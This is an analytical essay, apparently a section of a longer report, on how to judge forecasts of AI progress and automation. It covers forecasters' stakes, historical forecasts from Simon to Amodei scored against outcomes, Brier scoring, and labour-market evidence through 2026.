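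Critics often point to the timing of a forecast. Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* notes that Anthropic published three economic scenarios, including one with annual growth of 15%, two months before it went public, and argues that such forecasts sustain investment in AI. But most dates in 2026 were close to a financial event at Anthropic. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* lists funding rounds on 12 February and 28 May and a draft registration on 1 June. The company filed its S-1 in late October, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, and trading began on 19 November. About 210 days of the year fall within 30 days of one of these events, so a statement made on a random day has a 58% chance of looking suspicious. Tech Trenches also shows that Anthropic dropped a safety promise in the month of the February round, but is careful not to claim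 that the money was the cause. To make a case from timing, a critic would have to show that the company's forecast dates moved earlier before several funding rounds and later again after them.

Bets make it costly to exaggerate. Someone who really gives full automation by 2028 an 80% chance should be glad to risk $100 to win $50, since she gains $20 on average. If she refuses, her probability may be lower than she says. But she may also refuse because she thinks that money will be worth little after full automation, or that she won't be around to collect it. The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky solved that problem in 2017 by having Caplan, the sceptic, pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. With a real interest rate of 3%, this is a good deal for Yudkowsky only if he thinks AI has more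 than about a 27% chance of ending the world by then.

A bet on early automation is weaker evidence when it comes from an employee with shares in an AI company, because she already has far more money staked on the same outcome. Her other decisions may be more revealing, such as whether she still pays into a pension. A company's decisions may be revealing too. NDTV reports that the share of junior recruits among Anthropic's technical hires has fallen sharply, which the company attributes to its AI agents. This is consistent with its forecasts, though companies also cut junior hiring for other reasons.

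These tests are unnecessary if readers can check the argument without trusting its author. Anyone can redo an extrapolation of METR's time horizons, and the arithmetic is the same whoever publishes it. Suleyman published no calculation with his 18-month forecast, so readers have to decide how far to trust him. Many forecasts fall in between. METR's study of Anthropic, for instance, includes its reasoning but leaves out evidence that the company redacted.

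Even a forecaster who shows every step can serve an interest through his choice of inputs. Doubling times of 89 and 196 days are both defensible, but the dates they imply for AI completing year-long tasks are about two years apart. One such choice proves nothing, but a reader can check whether all the choices move the date in the same direction. If a forecaster with no preference makes five unrelated choices, the chance that all five favour an earlier date is (1/2)^5, or about 3%. In practice the choices are rarely unrelated. Someone who trusts recent data more than old data will pick the faster trend each time, even if he has no financial stake in the forecast.

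## How forecasts turned out once their dates had passed

A forecaster's record is the best guide to how far to trust their next forecast. Full automation hasn't happened, so every forecast of it whose date has passed was wrong, and nobody has a good record on it. Forecasts about single occupations and tasks are more informative, since some have partly come true and we can measure how late they were. To score any forecast, we need its exact wording and date, the forecaster's evidence, and their stake at the time.

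### Simon's twenty years

Herbert Simon forecast, without giving a probability, that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually cite a 1965 book for this sentence, but *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016) dates it to 1960. The twenty years ended in 1980, or in 1985 if we count from the book.

In the same passage, Simon predicted that people would still have plenty to do. He thought they would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of problem solving, and in face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had anything like high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in mind.

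This is only half convincing, because people can have a comparative advantage even if machines are better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can type 100 letters or clear two plots of land, while a person can type five letters or clear one plot. The machine gives up 50 letters for each plot it clears and the person gives up only five, so more gets done if the machine types and the person clears land. Simon could consistently believe that machines would be able to do all work and that people would go on working. The context shows that he wasn't forecasting mass unemployment, but his claim about what machines could do was as sweeping as the quotation suggests. His forecast was easier to fulfil than one of HLMI because it had no cost condition, but it still failed, since in 1985 no machine could clean a hotel room or take a phone call from an angry customer.

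Simon's evidence was a few programs he had written with his colleague Allen Newell, including one that proved theorems in logic. In a talk in 1957 he had already forecast that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. Some early researchers believed that a machine that had mastered chess would have mastered the core of human thinking. This belief turned out to be false, since the machine that won in 1997 could do almost nothing except play chess.

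Simon's stake was mainly his own reputation and that of a new field. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funds research for the US military, didn't spend heavily on AI until about 1963. Simon's university was one of the main recipients. That money can't explain his forecasts of 1957 and 1960, though the forecasts may have helped to attract it.

### Minsky, with and without the magazine

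Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation lasts 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. He pointed to machines that played games, learned to play them, and handled abstract mathematical problems and ordinary language. He gave no probability, but wrote that he was "convinced".

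Minsky's forecast covers "compartments of intellect" and leaves out manual work, so it is less ambitious than Simon's. It was plainly false in 1997. Somebody could argue that it has since come true, given what AI now does in mathematics and programming, but it would still be more than 25 years late.

Minsky had more money at stake in 1967 than Simon had in 1960. ARPA had given MIT $2.2 million in 1963 for a project that included Minsky's group, and the historian Daniel Crevier reports that about $3 million a year followed until the 1970s. But a promise about the 1990s would have been little help to an ARPA official deciding the next year's budget.

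People often attribute a much worse forecast to Minsky. In November 1970, Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human "in from three to eight years". According to the accounts that Muehlhauser collects, Minsky vehemently denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print, and wrote a long rebuttal. A researcher who had spent a lot of time with the journalist, Brad Darrach, recalled that many quotations in the article were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that a robot could explore the moon for months, when it could barely manage a straight corridor.

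Minsky denied the quotation in 1970, before the forecast could fail, so he wasn't trying to excuse a missed deadline. His later account of his views is less reliable. He said he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that range before 1981. Nobody can now establish what Minsky told Darrach, so it would be unfair to count the quotation as a failed forecast.

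### What their colleagues expected

Some of Simon and Minsky's contemporaries were more cautious. In 1961 Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought at the time that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

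The earliest known survey of researchers dates from 1972. Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would reach adult human intelligence. 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50. (The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.) Nearly three quarters expected a longer wait than Simon had forecast twelve years earlier.

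But the typical respondent to Michie's survey was still too early. About 59% chose a date within 50 years, by 2022, and no system in 2022 matched an adult's intelligence in every area. The survey is good evidence that not everyone in the field expected thinking machines by the 1980s, and also that moderate researchers can be wrong in the same direction as the famous optimists. It doesn't show what they would have answered in 1960. By 1972 several early projects had disappointed their funders, which probably made everyone more careful.

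The mathematician I. J. Good was just as optimistic, though he had no AI laboratory to finance. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. He wrote that once it could design better machines, people would no longer need to work. By 1970 he expected such a machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, so his estimate of the remaining wait had grown from 20 years to 24.

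Muehlhauser concludes that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people exaggerate it by repeating a few quotations out of context. He also thinks the boom of the early 1980s concerned expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to narrow problems, and had little to do with human-level machines. The collection he examined contains only three forecasts of anything like HLMI published between 1971 and 1992.

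He had an interest in this conclusion too. He wrote the study for Open Philanthropy, which was deciding how seriously to take the risks of advanced AI, and he had previously led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). "AI researchers have always cried wolf" is a popular reason for ignoring those risks, so it suited him to weaken that argument. However, he quotes his sources at enough length for readers to check his reading of them, and he still calls the forecasts of a few prominent researchers wildly unrealistic. He admits that he might have believed those forecasts if he had spent less than 15 hours studying the field and had talked mostly to optimists.

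He didn't investigate how funding responded to hype, but he quotes a relevant remark by Patrick Winston, who succeeded Minsky as head of MIT's laboratory. Winston told Fortune in 1982 that when money for AI was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". People in his position rarely say this, and Winston had little to gain by it. Exaggeration could also lead to funding cuts. After a committee reported in 1966 that useful machine translation was nowhere in sight, the US government cancelled its funding for such projects. A critical report in 1973 led Britain to end support for AI at all but two universities. But historians disagree about the overall effect, and one, Nils Nilsson, writes that promising applications kept total funding up through the 1970s.

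### Radiologists

Forecasts about a single occupation are easier to score. At a conference in Toronto in late 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that people "should stop training radiologists now". He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but added that it might take ten. Those deadlines passed in late 2021 and late 2026.

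Hinton had real evidence for his forecast. Since 2012 neural networks had become far better at recognising what a picture shows, and they could learn from more scans than any doctor sees in a lifetime. He worked part-time for Google, which was developing software to read medical images, but there is no sign that he stood to earn much from radiology. His scientific reputation, however, was tied to deep learning.

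Hospitals still employ radiologists to read scans, and have been short of them. Deena Mousa reported in a 2025 essay for Works in Progress that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year, and that the average radiologist earned $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had over 400 radiologists, 55% more than when Hinton made his forecast.

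AI has done far better at reading images than these figures suggest. In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, AI support reduced the number of readings radiologists did by 44%, and they found more cancers than with the usual two readers. But Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI did all of that work, a department could handle the same number of patients with 64% of its radiologists. It would need all its radiologists again once the number of patients had grown by 56% (1 / 0.64 ≈ 1.56), and cheaper, faster scans encourage doctors to order more.

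Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That fairly describes his technical claim, but it doesn't justify his advice about training radiologists, which concerned the whole occupation and assumed that reading scans was nearly all of the job.

### A million robotaxis

On 22 April 2019, at a Tesla investor event, Elon Musk said, "Next year for sure, we will have over a million robotaxis on the road." Hetzner (2024) recalls in *Expert argues AI won't lead to mass layoffs for workers anytime soon* that each car was to earn its owner the equivalent of $30,000 a year. Musk argued that Tesla was already building cars with the necessary cameras and computers, so a software update could turn them all into taxis. He acknowledged that regulators might not approve this everywhere.

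Musk had an obvious financial stake in the forecast. Two days after he made it, Tesla reported a quarterly loss of $702 million, and within two weeks it raised more than $2 billion from investors. CNBC reported that Musk told some of them on a call that self-driving would make Tesla a $500 billion company, more than ten times its value at the time.

Tesla had no robotaxis at the end of 2020. It opened a small paid service in Austin in June 2025, at first with a Tesla employee in the passenger seat. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company and runs the largest American service, had about 2,500 driverless taxis in November 2025. Even if that fleet has since quadrupled, it is 1% of the million robotaxis Musk forecast. Waymo was giving around 400,000 paid rides a week by February 2026. Hetzner described progress in 2024 as painfully slow. Progress has since become much faster, but Musk's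 forecast still hasn't come true six years after its date.

The mistake seems to have cost Tesla's shareholders nothing. The company had no robotaxis when its value passed $500 billion in November 2020, a few weeks before the deadline.

### The 47%

In *The Future of Employment*, published in September 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US employment was in occupations at high risk of automation. They thought machines might be able to take over these occupations in "perhaps a decade or two". Counting from publication, that means between 2023 and 2033, so the later date has not yet passed.

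Frey and Osborne, together with machine-learning researchers, first judged by hand whether machines could take over each of 70 occupations. They then fitted a statistical model to those judgements, using nine features of an occupation, such as originality, negotiation and finger dexterity, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. They counted a probability above 70% as high risk, and the 47% is the share of workers in high-risk occupations. It is an estimate of feasibility, though many people quote it as a forecast of job losses.

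US payroll employment grew from about 136 million in 2013 to about 159 million in 2025. This does not refute Frey and Osborne, who never predicted that half of all jobs would disappear soon. Their ranking of occupations has held up less well. They gave accountants a 94% chance of automation and software developers and writers about 4% each, yet programming is now one of the things AI does best. Their estimate of the total share of jobs at risk could still prove right, even if it includes many of the wrong occupations.

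In a 2016 working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated that a much lower share of US jobs, 9%, was at high risk. They used a survey of workers' own tasks, because two people in the same occupation can do quite different work. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, but only 24% of these clerks said in the survey that they worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact.

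Looking at individual jobs is an improvement, but part of the drop from 47% to 9% may come from the 70% cut-off for high risk. Suppose half of all workers have a 90% risk and the other half 30%. The average risk is 60%, and half of the workers are at high risk. If better data show that everyone's risk is 60%, the average is unchanged but nobody is at high risk. A method that finds more variation within occupations and less between them can therefore lower the headline figure without any evidence that machines will be able to do less.

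Neither team sold automation, though both gained attention. The OECD advises governments, which may prefer an estimate as low as 9%, but nothing suggests that this affected the calculation. Neither estimate is much help in judging the effects of AI that can hold a conversation, a skill that in 2016 seemed likely to protect bookkeepers from automation.

### Ninety percent of the code

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations in New York that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He added that programmers would still have to decide what the software should do. The deadlines for the two forecasts were 10 September 2025 and 10 March 2026.

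He didn't say whose code he meant, and he presented no calculation. He had a stake in the forecast, because Anthropic had released a preview of its programming tool, Claude Code, in February and had raised $3.5 billion a week before the speech. But he could watch programmers use the newest models before anyone outside the company could, so his forecast is a good case for seeing whether inside knowledge makes up for any bias a stake creates.

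The most generous reading is that he meant code at Anthropic. The company and its staff have given several figures for the share of that code written by AI, and they don't seem to agree. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026) treated the forecast as fulfilled by January 2026. Nolan's *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (2026) reported three more figures the same month, one of them from Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave the figure for May, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* quotes the newest one from the announcement of Claude Fable 5.2.

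| Date | What the figure covers | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | All code merged at Anthropic | Low single digits |
| January 2026 | Software behind new versions of Claude | Over 90% |
| January 2026 | Claude Code | About 90% |
| January 2026 | Whole company, according to Cherny | "Pretty much 100%" |
| January 2026 | Whole company, according to a spokesperson | 70% to 90% |
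| May 2026 | All code merged at Anthropic | Over 80% |
| November 2026 | All code merged at Anthropic | Over 90% |

Most of the conflict disappears once we separate figures for the whole company from figures for particular products. The spokesperson's company-wide figure of 70% to 90% in January is consistent with "over 80%" in May and "over 90%" in November. The two January figures of around 90% cover particular products, whose teams presumably relied on Claude more than the rest of the company did. Only Cherny's figure doesn't fit, probably because he generalised from himself and his team, and he hadn't written a line by hand for two months.

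Anthropic would hardly have written "more than 80%" in May 2026 if it could have claimed 90%. The company as a whole therefore probably passed 90% between May and November 2026, eight to fourteen months after the September 2025 deadline. Amodei had forecast six months at most, and it probably took fourteen to twenty. His second forecast also failed, because the share was still well short of "essentially all" in March 2026, although his use of "may" makes it hard to hold him to it.

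Amodei's forecast clearly missed, but by a small margin for this field. In March 2025 Claude wrote very little of Anthropic's code, and a forecast that it would take ten years to reach 90% would have been much further off than his. On this reading, his inside knowledge of the company seems to have helped.

Outsiders can't verify any of these figures. When Anthropic published its May figure, the company was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public (Fortune, 2026), so it had good reason to impress investors. But the May figure is lower than the one Cherny claimed in January, and a company that only wanted to impress would have repeated the higher number. The definition matters too. *Anthropic lansează Claude Fable 5.2*, a Romanian news report (Moise, 2026), describes the November figure as the share of code changes written with Claude's help under engineers' supervision. That could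 include changes an engineer partly wrote, whereas the announcement said Claude "authored" them.

A high share of the code also doesn't mean that people write much less of it. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of it, the engineer's own part was

8 × 0.2 = 1.6

times everything she had merged per day in 2024. At 90% it would be 0.8 times. Claude may therefore have added a great deal of code without taking much away from the engineers, at least until the middle of 2026. Anthropic itself warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. And its engineers still choose the goals and review much of the result, so writing 90% of the code is far from doing 90% of a programmer's job.

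If Amodei meant the world's code, the forecast did much worse. Nolan cites an AI-written share of about 30% at Microsoft, which its chief executive gave in April 2025, and a similar share at Salesforce. A study in Science found that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions that American programmers posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. These figures are too old to show what had happened by September 2025, since Microsoft's dates from the month after the speech and the Science data end around the beginning of 2025. But for the forecast to come true, the share would have had to triple almost everywhere within about half a year, and nobody has published evidence that it did. Even Anthropic didn't reach the forecast level until 2026.

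Amodei made his next forecast before the last deadline had passed. Nolan reports that at Davos in January 2026, Amodei predicted that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish. That is much harder than writing code, and the latest date for the forecast is January 2027.

### Why the famous failures mislead

The failed forecasts of full automation were all too early, but this doesn't show that such forecasts usually are, because the same thing would happen if forecasters had no bias. Suppose full automation arrives in 2060 and a hundred people forecast it, one for each year from 2011 to 2110. Their average forecast is almost exactly right. By the end of 2026, sixteen of the dates have passed, and all sixteen forecasts have failed. The forecasts of 2020 and 2100 are both wrong by 40 years, but nobody can show that the later one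 is wrong until 2060.

People also choose which failures to repeat. Muehlhauser points out that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no date for human-level machines, and that sceptics may have had less reason to write one down. Of the 65 forecasts in the collection he studied, about 70% came from three groups, namely the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Contractors working with MIRI had compiled it and may have found mainly what their own acquaintances read. (The database of Armstrong and Sotala has the same origin.)

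Many forecasts have been too late, but they attract less ridicule than those that were too early. Cotra's biological anchors forecast now looks too late. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict the best AI score on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. They predicted 13%, and the actual figure was 50%. Hardly anyone outside the field remembers this, because forecasters look cautious rather than foolish when AI improves sooner than they predicted.

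We can't use the cases in the table to estimate how often early forecasts fail, and there are too few to show whether a larger stake leads to a larger error. Musk had the largest stake in an immediate share sale and made one of the worst forecasts, which is consistent with such a link. Amodei also had a great deal to gain and missed by about a year. Good and Hinton had little to sell and were also wrong, so the lack of a financial stake was not a good reason to trust a forecast.

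The forecasters' mistakes were more alike than their incentives. Simon extrapolated from theorems and chess to all work, Hinton from recognising images to a medical specialty, and Musk from cars with the right cameras to a taxi service. In a 1982 article that Muehlhauser quotes, Fortune called this the "first-step fallacy", in which people see a simple program succeed and conclude that a useful thinking machine is only a step away. Winston's remark about funding suggests that having something to gain can encourage this mistake, but enthusiasm alone can also cause it.

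The table counts lateness from the last date that each forecaster allowed.

| Forecast | Last date | Stake at the time | Outcome by December 2026 | How late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon (1957): computer is chess champion | 1967 | Reputation, new field | Happened in 1997 | 30 years |
| Good (1959): really useful artificial brain | About 1989 | No AI laboratory to fund | False in 1989; arguable today | Over 30 years |
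| Simon (1960): machines can do any work | 1980 | Reputation, new field | Hasn't happened | 46 years so far |
| Minsky (1967): AI "substantially solved" | About 1997 | Military research funding | False in 1997; arguable today | Over 25 years |
| Minsky (1970): average human intelligence | 1978 | Military research funding | Minsky denied saying it | Not scored |
| Frey and Osborne (2013): 47% of US jobs automatable | 2033 | Academic reputation | Still open | Not due |
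| Hinton (2016): AI better than radiologists | Late 2026 | Reputation, job at Google | True of some image reading, not of the whole job | Five years past his first date |
| Musk (2019): a million Tesla robotaxis | End of 2020 | Tesla's share price and fundraising | Hasn't happened | 6 years so far |
| Amodei (2025): AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Anthropic's funding and coding tool | Reached at Anthropic in 2026; no evidence that it holds worldwide | 8 to 14 months at Anthropic |
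| Amodei (2025): AI may write nearly all code | March 2026 | Anthropic's funding and coding tool | Over 90% at Anthropic | 9 months so far |

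## How to check a forecast before its date arrives

Most forecast dates for full automation are still in the future, and waiting for them is a slow way to find out who is right. If an optimist thinks full automation has a 20% chance of arriving in any given year and a sceptic thinks 5%, the optimist expects a year without it with 80% probability and the sceptic with 95%. Each such year therefore favours the sceptic by a likelihood ratio of only 0.95 / 0.8 ≈ 1.2. After five of them the ratio is about 2.4, and a reader who began undecided between the two would be about 70% sure that the sceptic was right.

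We can check a forecast sooner by working out what should already have happened if it is on track. If machines are to do all work by 2035, they should be finishing whole projects to a client's satisfaction well before then, and employers should be paying for this. Ideally the forecaster names and dates these steps in advance. Otherwise critics and supporters will each pick the steps that suit their case.

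Graders can also state in advance what evidence would reverse their verdicts, which makes a bad grade harder to defend later. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for every verdict it gives on the main predictions of a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected AGI by 2027. It rates three predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and the other four as open or too early to grade.

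### Scores and revisions

If a forecast has a probability, we can score it with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For a forecast of 80%, this gives

it happened: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
it didn't happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster's score is her average over many questions, since anyone can be lucky once. She can't expect to improve it by exaggerating her confidence. If she believes an event is 70% likely, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 by saying so, and 0.30 by claiming to be certain it will happen.

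If predictions come without probabilities, a grader can only count hits. The State of AI Report, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes every year, ends with about ten predictions, and the next edition grades them. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Few commentators grade their own predictions in public. But we can't tell whether 48% is a good hit rate without knowing how likely each prediction seemed when it was made.

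A forecaster's record of revisions is useful even before any of her forecasts come due. If there is no news, her date should stay the same as the wait gets shorter, but some forecasters keep moving the date later. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, calls the extreme case Platt's law, after Charles Platt, who observed that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about 30 years away. In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers' date for the typical milestone moved three years later between 2016 and 2022, so the wait shortened by three years instead of six.

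Revisions should also be hard to predict. If everyone can see that a forecaster will postpone her date again next year, she should postpone it now. Ten postponements in a row therefore count against her before any deadline has passed. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, so its revisions don't show this pattern, though large swings suggest that the earlier dates were less certain than they looked.

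### Forecasts of what AI can do

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a forecasting tournament on AI progress from Metaculus. It had 111 questions, which looked ahead between six months and more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had a clear answer. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked where each answer fell in the probability distribution that Metaculus had forecast. He found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress. But forecasters underestimated AI's scores on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and of the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though this could easily be chance.

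Prieto notes that this fits the view that AI does surprisingly well on tests while its effects on the world lag behind, but he doubts that view. Some of the questions about computing power concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. The number of new papers in a six-month period depends a lot on when conference deadlines fall. Most questions also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after, so they provide little evidence about the years since.

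The forecasts weren't very accurate either, despite prize money. About 70% scored better than spreading the probability evenly over the whole range would have, and the average score was well below Metaculus's average for questions of that type. Prieto worked for the foundation that had commissioned the forecasts, and he warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked his results. But he published his calculations, and someone trying to promote the tournament would be unlikely to invent a finding of "no overall bias".

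The AI Impacts surveys allow a longer comparison, because they asked about 32 milestones in both 2016 and 2022. With the help of judges, Alexander worked out which ones AI had reached by 2023. Six milestones came earlier than the 2016 respondents' 50% dates and six were late, about what we would expect from unbiased forecasters. The 2022 respondents did far worse, with nine milestones coming earlier than their 50% dates and none later. They had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

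Alexander found no late milestones when he graded the 2022 survey in 2023, but none could have been late yet, because the earliest 50% date was 2024. The eight milestones that came early are better evidence that the forecasts were off. If the respondents' probabilities had been sound, only about three of the 32 should have come that early.

AI had reached three of the nine milestones before AI Impacts asked about them. For example, a program had beaten professional poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected this in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more within three months of the survey, though respondents had expected these to take four to ten years. The order they expected also correlated only weakly with the actual order, at 0.1 to 0.2. The milestone they expected first was beating people at the video game Angry Birds, which AI still had not done in 2023.

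More recent evidence points the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in 2026 that benchmark results suggested the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating progress. The institute was judging a panel it had spent years assembling, but its finding was unfavorable to the panel.

There are exceptions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written jointly with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, analyses a survey by the website AI Digest. The respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. OpenAI later audited problems that models often failed and found faulty tests in more than half of them, so flaws in the benchmark may explain part of the shortfall. The same respondents underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about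 two.

### AI 2027 after its first year

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most scenarios because it makes many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compares its own quantitative predictions for 2025 with what happened and gives each a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. It puts the overall pace at about 0.65.

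That figure depends on how the authors averaged. Seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule. To keep these from dominating, they averaged within each category first and got 58% to 66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They chose the method that gave the lower score, so their averaging doesn't seem generous to their own forecast.

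The categories differed a good deal:

- **Software repair:** The scenario had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%.
- **Revenue:** OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario.
- **Valuation:** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
- **Time horizon:** METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as on a central path of the authors' April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph they had published, which contained an error.

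A grader who holds forecasters to what they published would use 0.66 for the time horizon, since it corresponds to the curve readers saw. The forecasters disclosed the error and gave both figures.

The pace of progress so far can be converted into a new date. The scenario's rapid takeoff starts in January 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, reaching that point would take 21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months, which moves the start to December 2027. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing and staff, and arrived at mid-2028. The conversion assumes that everything moves at the same pace, although the authors' own grades range from far behind schedule to slightly ahead of it.

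They later revised the 65% upwards. Part of the original shortfall came from their estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. They told a reviewer on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the starting level, not because they had found that the speed-up was growing more slowly. They also wrote that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading.

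The scenario's forecasts for the end of 2026 are nearly due. In the scenario, AI research is then going 1.9 times as fast as it would without AI, and METR's November study of Anthropic implies about 1.7. The leading company in the scenario has $55 billion in annual revenue and is worth $2.5 trillion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, but its offer price valued it at only $1.5 trillion. The forecast of an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks will be hard to check because, as Kinniment and colleagues warn, capabilities are getting harder to measure.

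The authors also judged most of the scenario's descriptions to be on pace, but these grades are weaker evidence. For example, they described the AI agents of 2025 as "impressive in theory" but "in practice unreliable", which would have fitted a wide range of outcomes. An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, is more useful. It looked at the specific predictions for August 2025 and concluded that they had come true in September.

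### Half of the entry-level jobs

On 28 May 2025 Axios published an interview in which Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He gave no probability, and the word "could" makes the statement almost impossible to refute, even in 2030. He has also softened it since. But many people took it as a forecast, in which case its window runs from May 2026 to May 2030.

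Unemployment was about 4.2% when he spoke. What it should be now depends on the path it takes to 10% or 20%.

| Path from May 2025 to May 2030 | Unemployment expected in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Straight line to 20% | 8.9% |
| Straight line to 10% | 5.9% |
| To 10%, with the AI-related part doubling every year | 4.7% |
| To 10%, with the AI-related part doubling every six months | 4.2% |

The actual unemployment rate was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Among people aged 25 and over with a bachelor's degree, who hold most white-collar jobs, it was 2.4%. The early end of Amodei's window has passed without the predicted rise, and unemployment isn't climbing steadily towards 10% either. The last row of the table shows that these figures are weak evidence about whether unemployment will rise suddenly in 2029.

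Unemployment fell because the labour force shrank, not because more people found work. Employment was 123,000 lower than a year before, but the labour force was smaller by about a million, and people who stop looking for a job don't count as unemployed. If 62.5% of adults were still in the labour force, as in November 2025, and all the additional people were looking for work, unemployment would be about 5.1%. That is still far below 10%, and AI need not be the reason. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) attributes the smaller number of job seekers to immigration restrictions and retirements. It also reports that building data centres is creating manual jobs, so some of AI's effect on employment is positive for now.

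The general unemployment rate is only a rough measure of how beginners are doing. The best-known study of beginners, by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses the records of a large payroll company. They rank occupations by how much of the work AI can do and compare young workers in the most exposed occupations with their peers in others, adjusting for changes that affect a whole firm. In August 2025 they found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13% relative to their peers since late 2022. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, found a gap of 19%. In the original study, older workers in the same occupations had fared much better.

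If half of all entry-level office jobs disappeared at a steady rate over five years, 15% would be gone by November 2026. The 19% gap isn't directly comparable, because it counts from 2022, covers only the most exposed occupations, and would also grow if employment rose elsewhere. If the two versions are comparable, the gap widened by about six points in a year, compared with the ten that Amodei's forecast implies.

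Critics doubt that AI caused the gap. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic stopped recruiting. Comparing workers within the same firm accounts for a downturn that hits all its staff equally, but not for one in which firms stop hiring junior programmers first, as they might have done without AI. In 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale found no clear break in how fast the mix of occupations was changing after ChatGPT came out. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and ruled out average effects of chatbots on earnings or hours of more than 1%. Their data end in 2024, before AI agents were much use, and an average can hide losses among beginners. The best reply to the critics is that the gap is widening, even though the effect of the 2022 rate rises should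 have faded by now.

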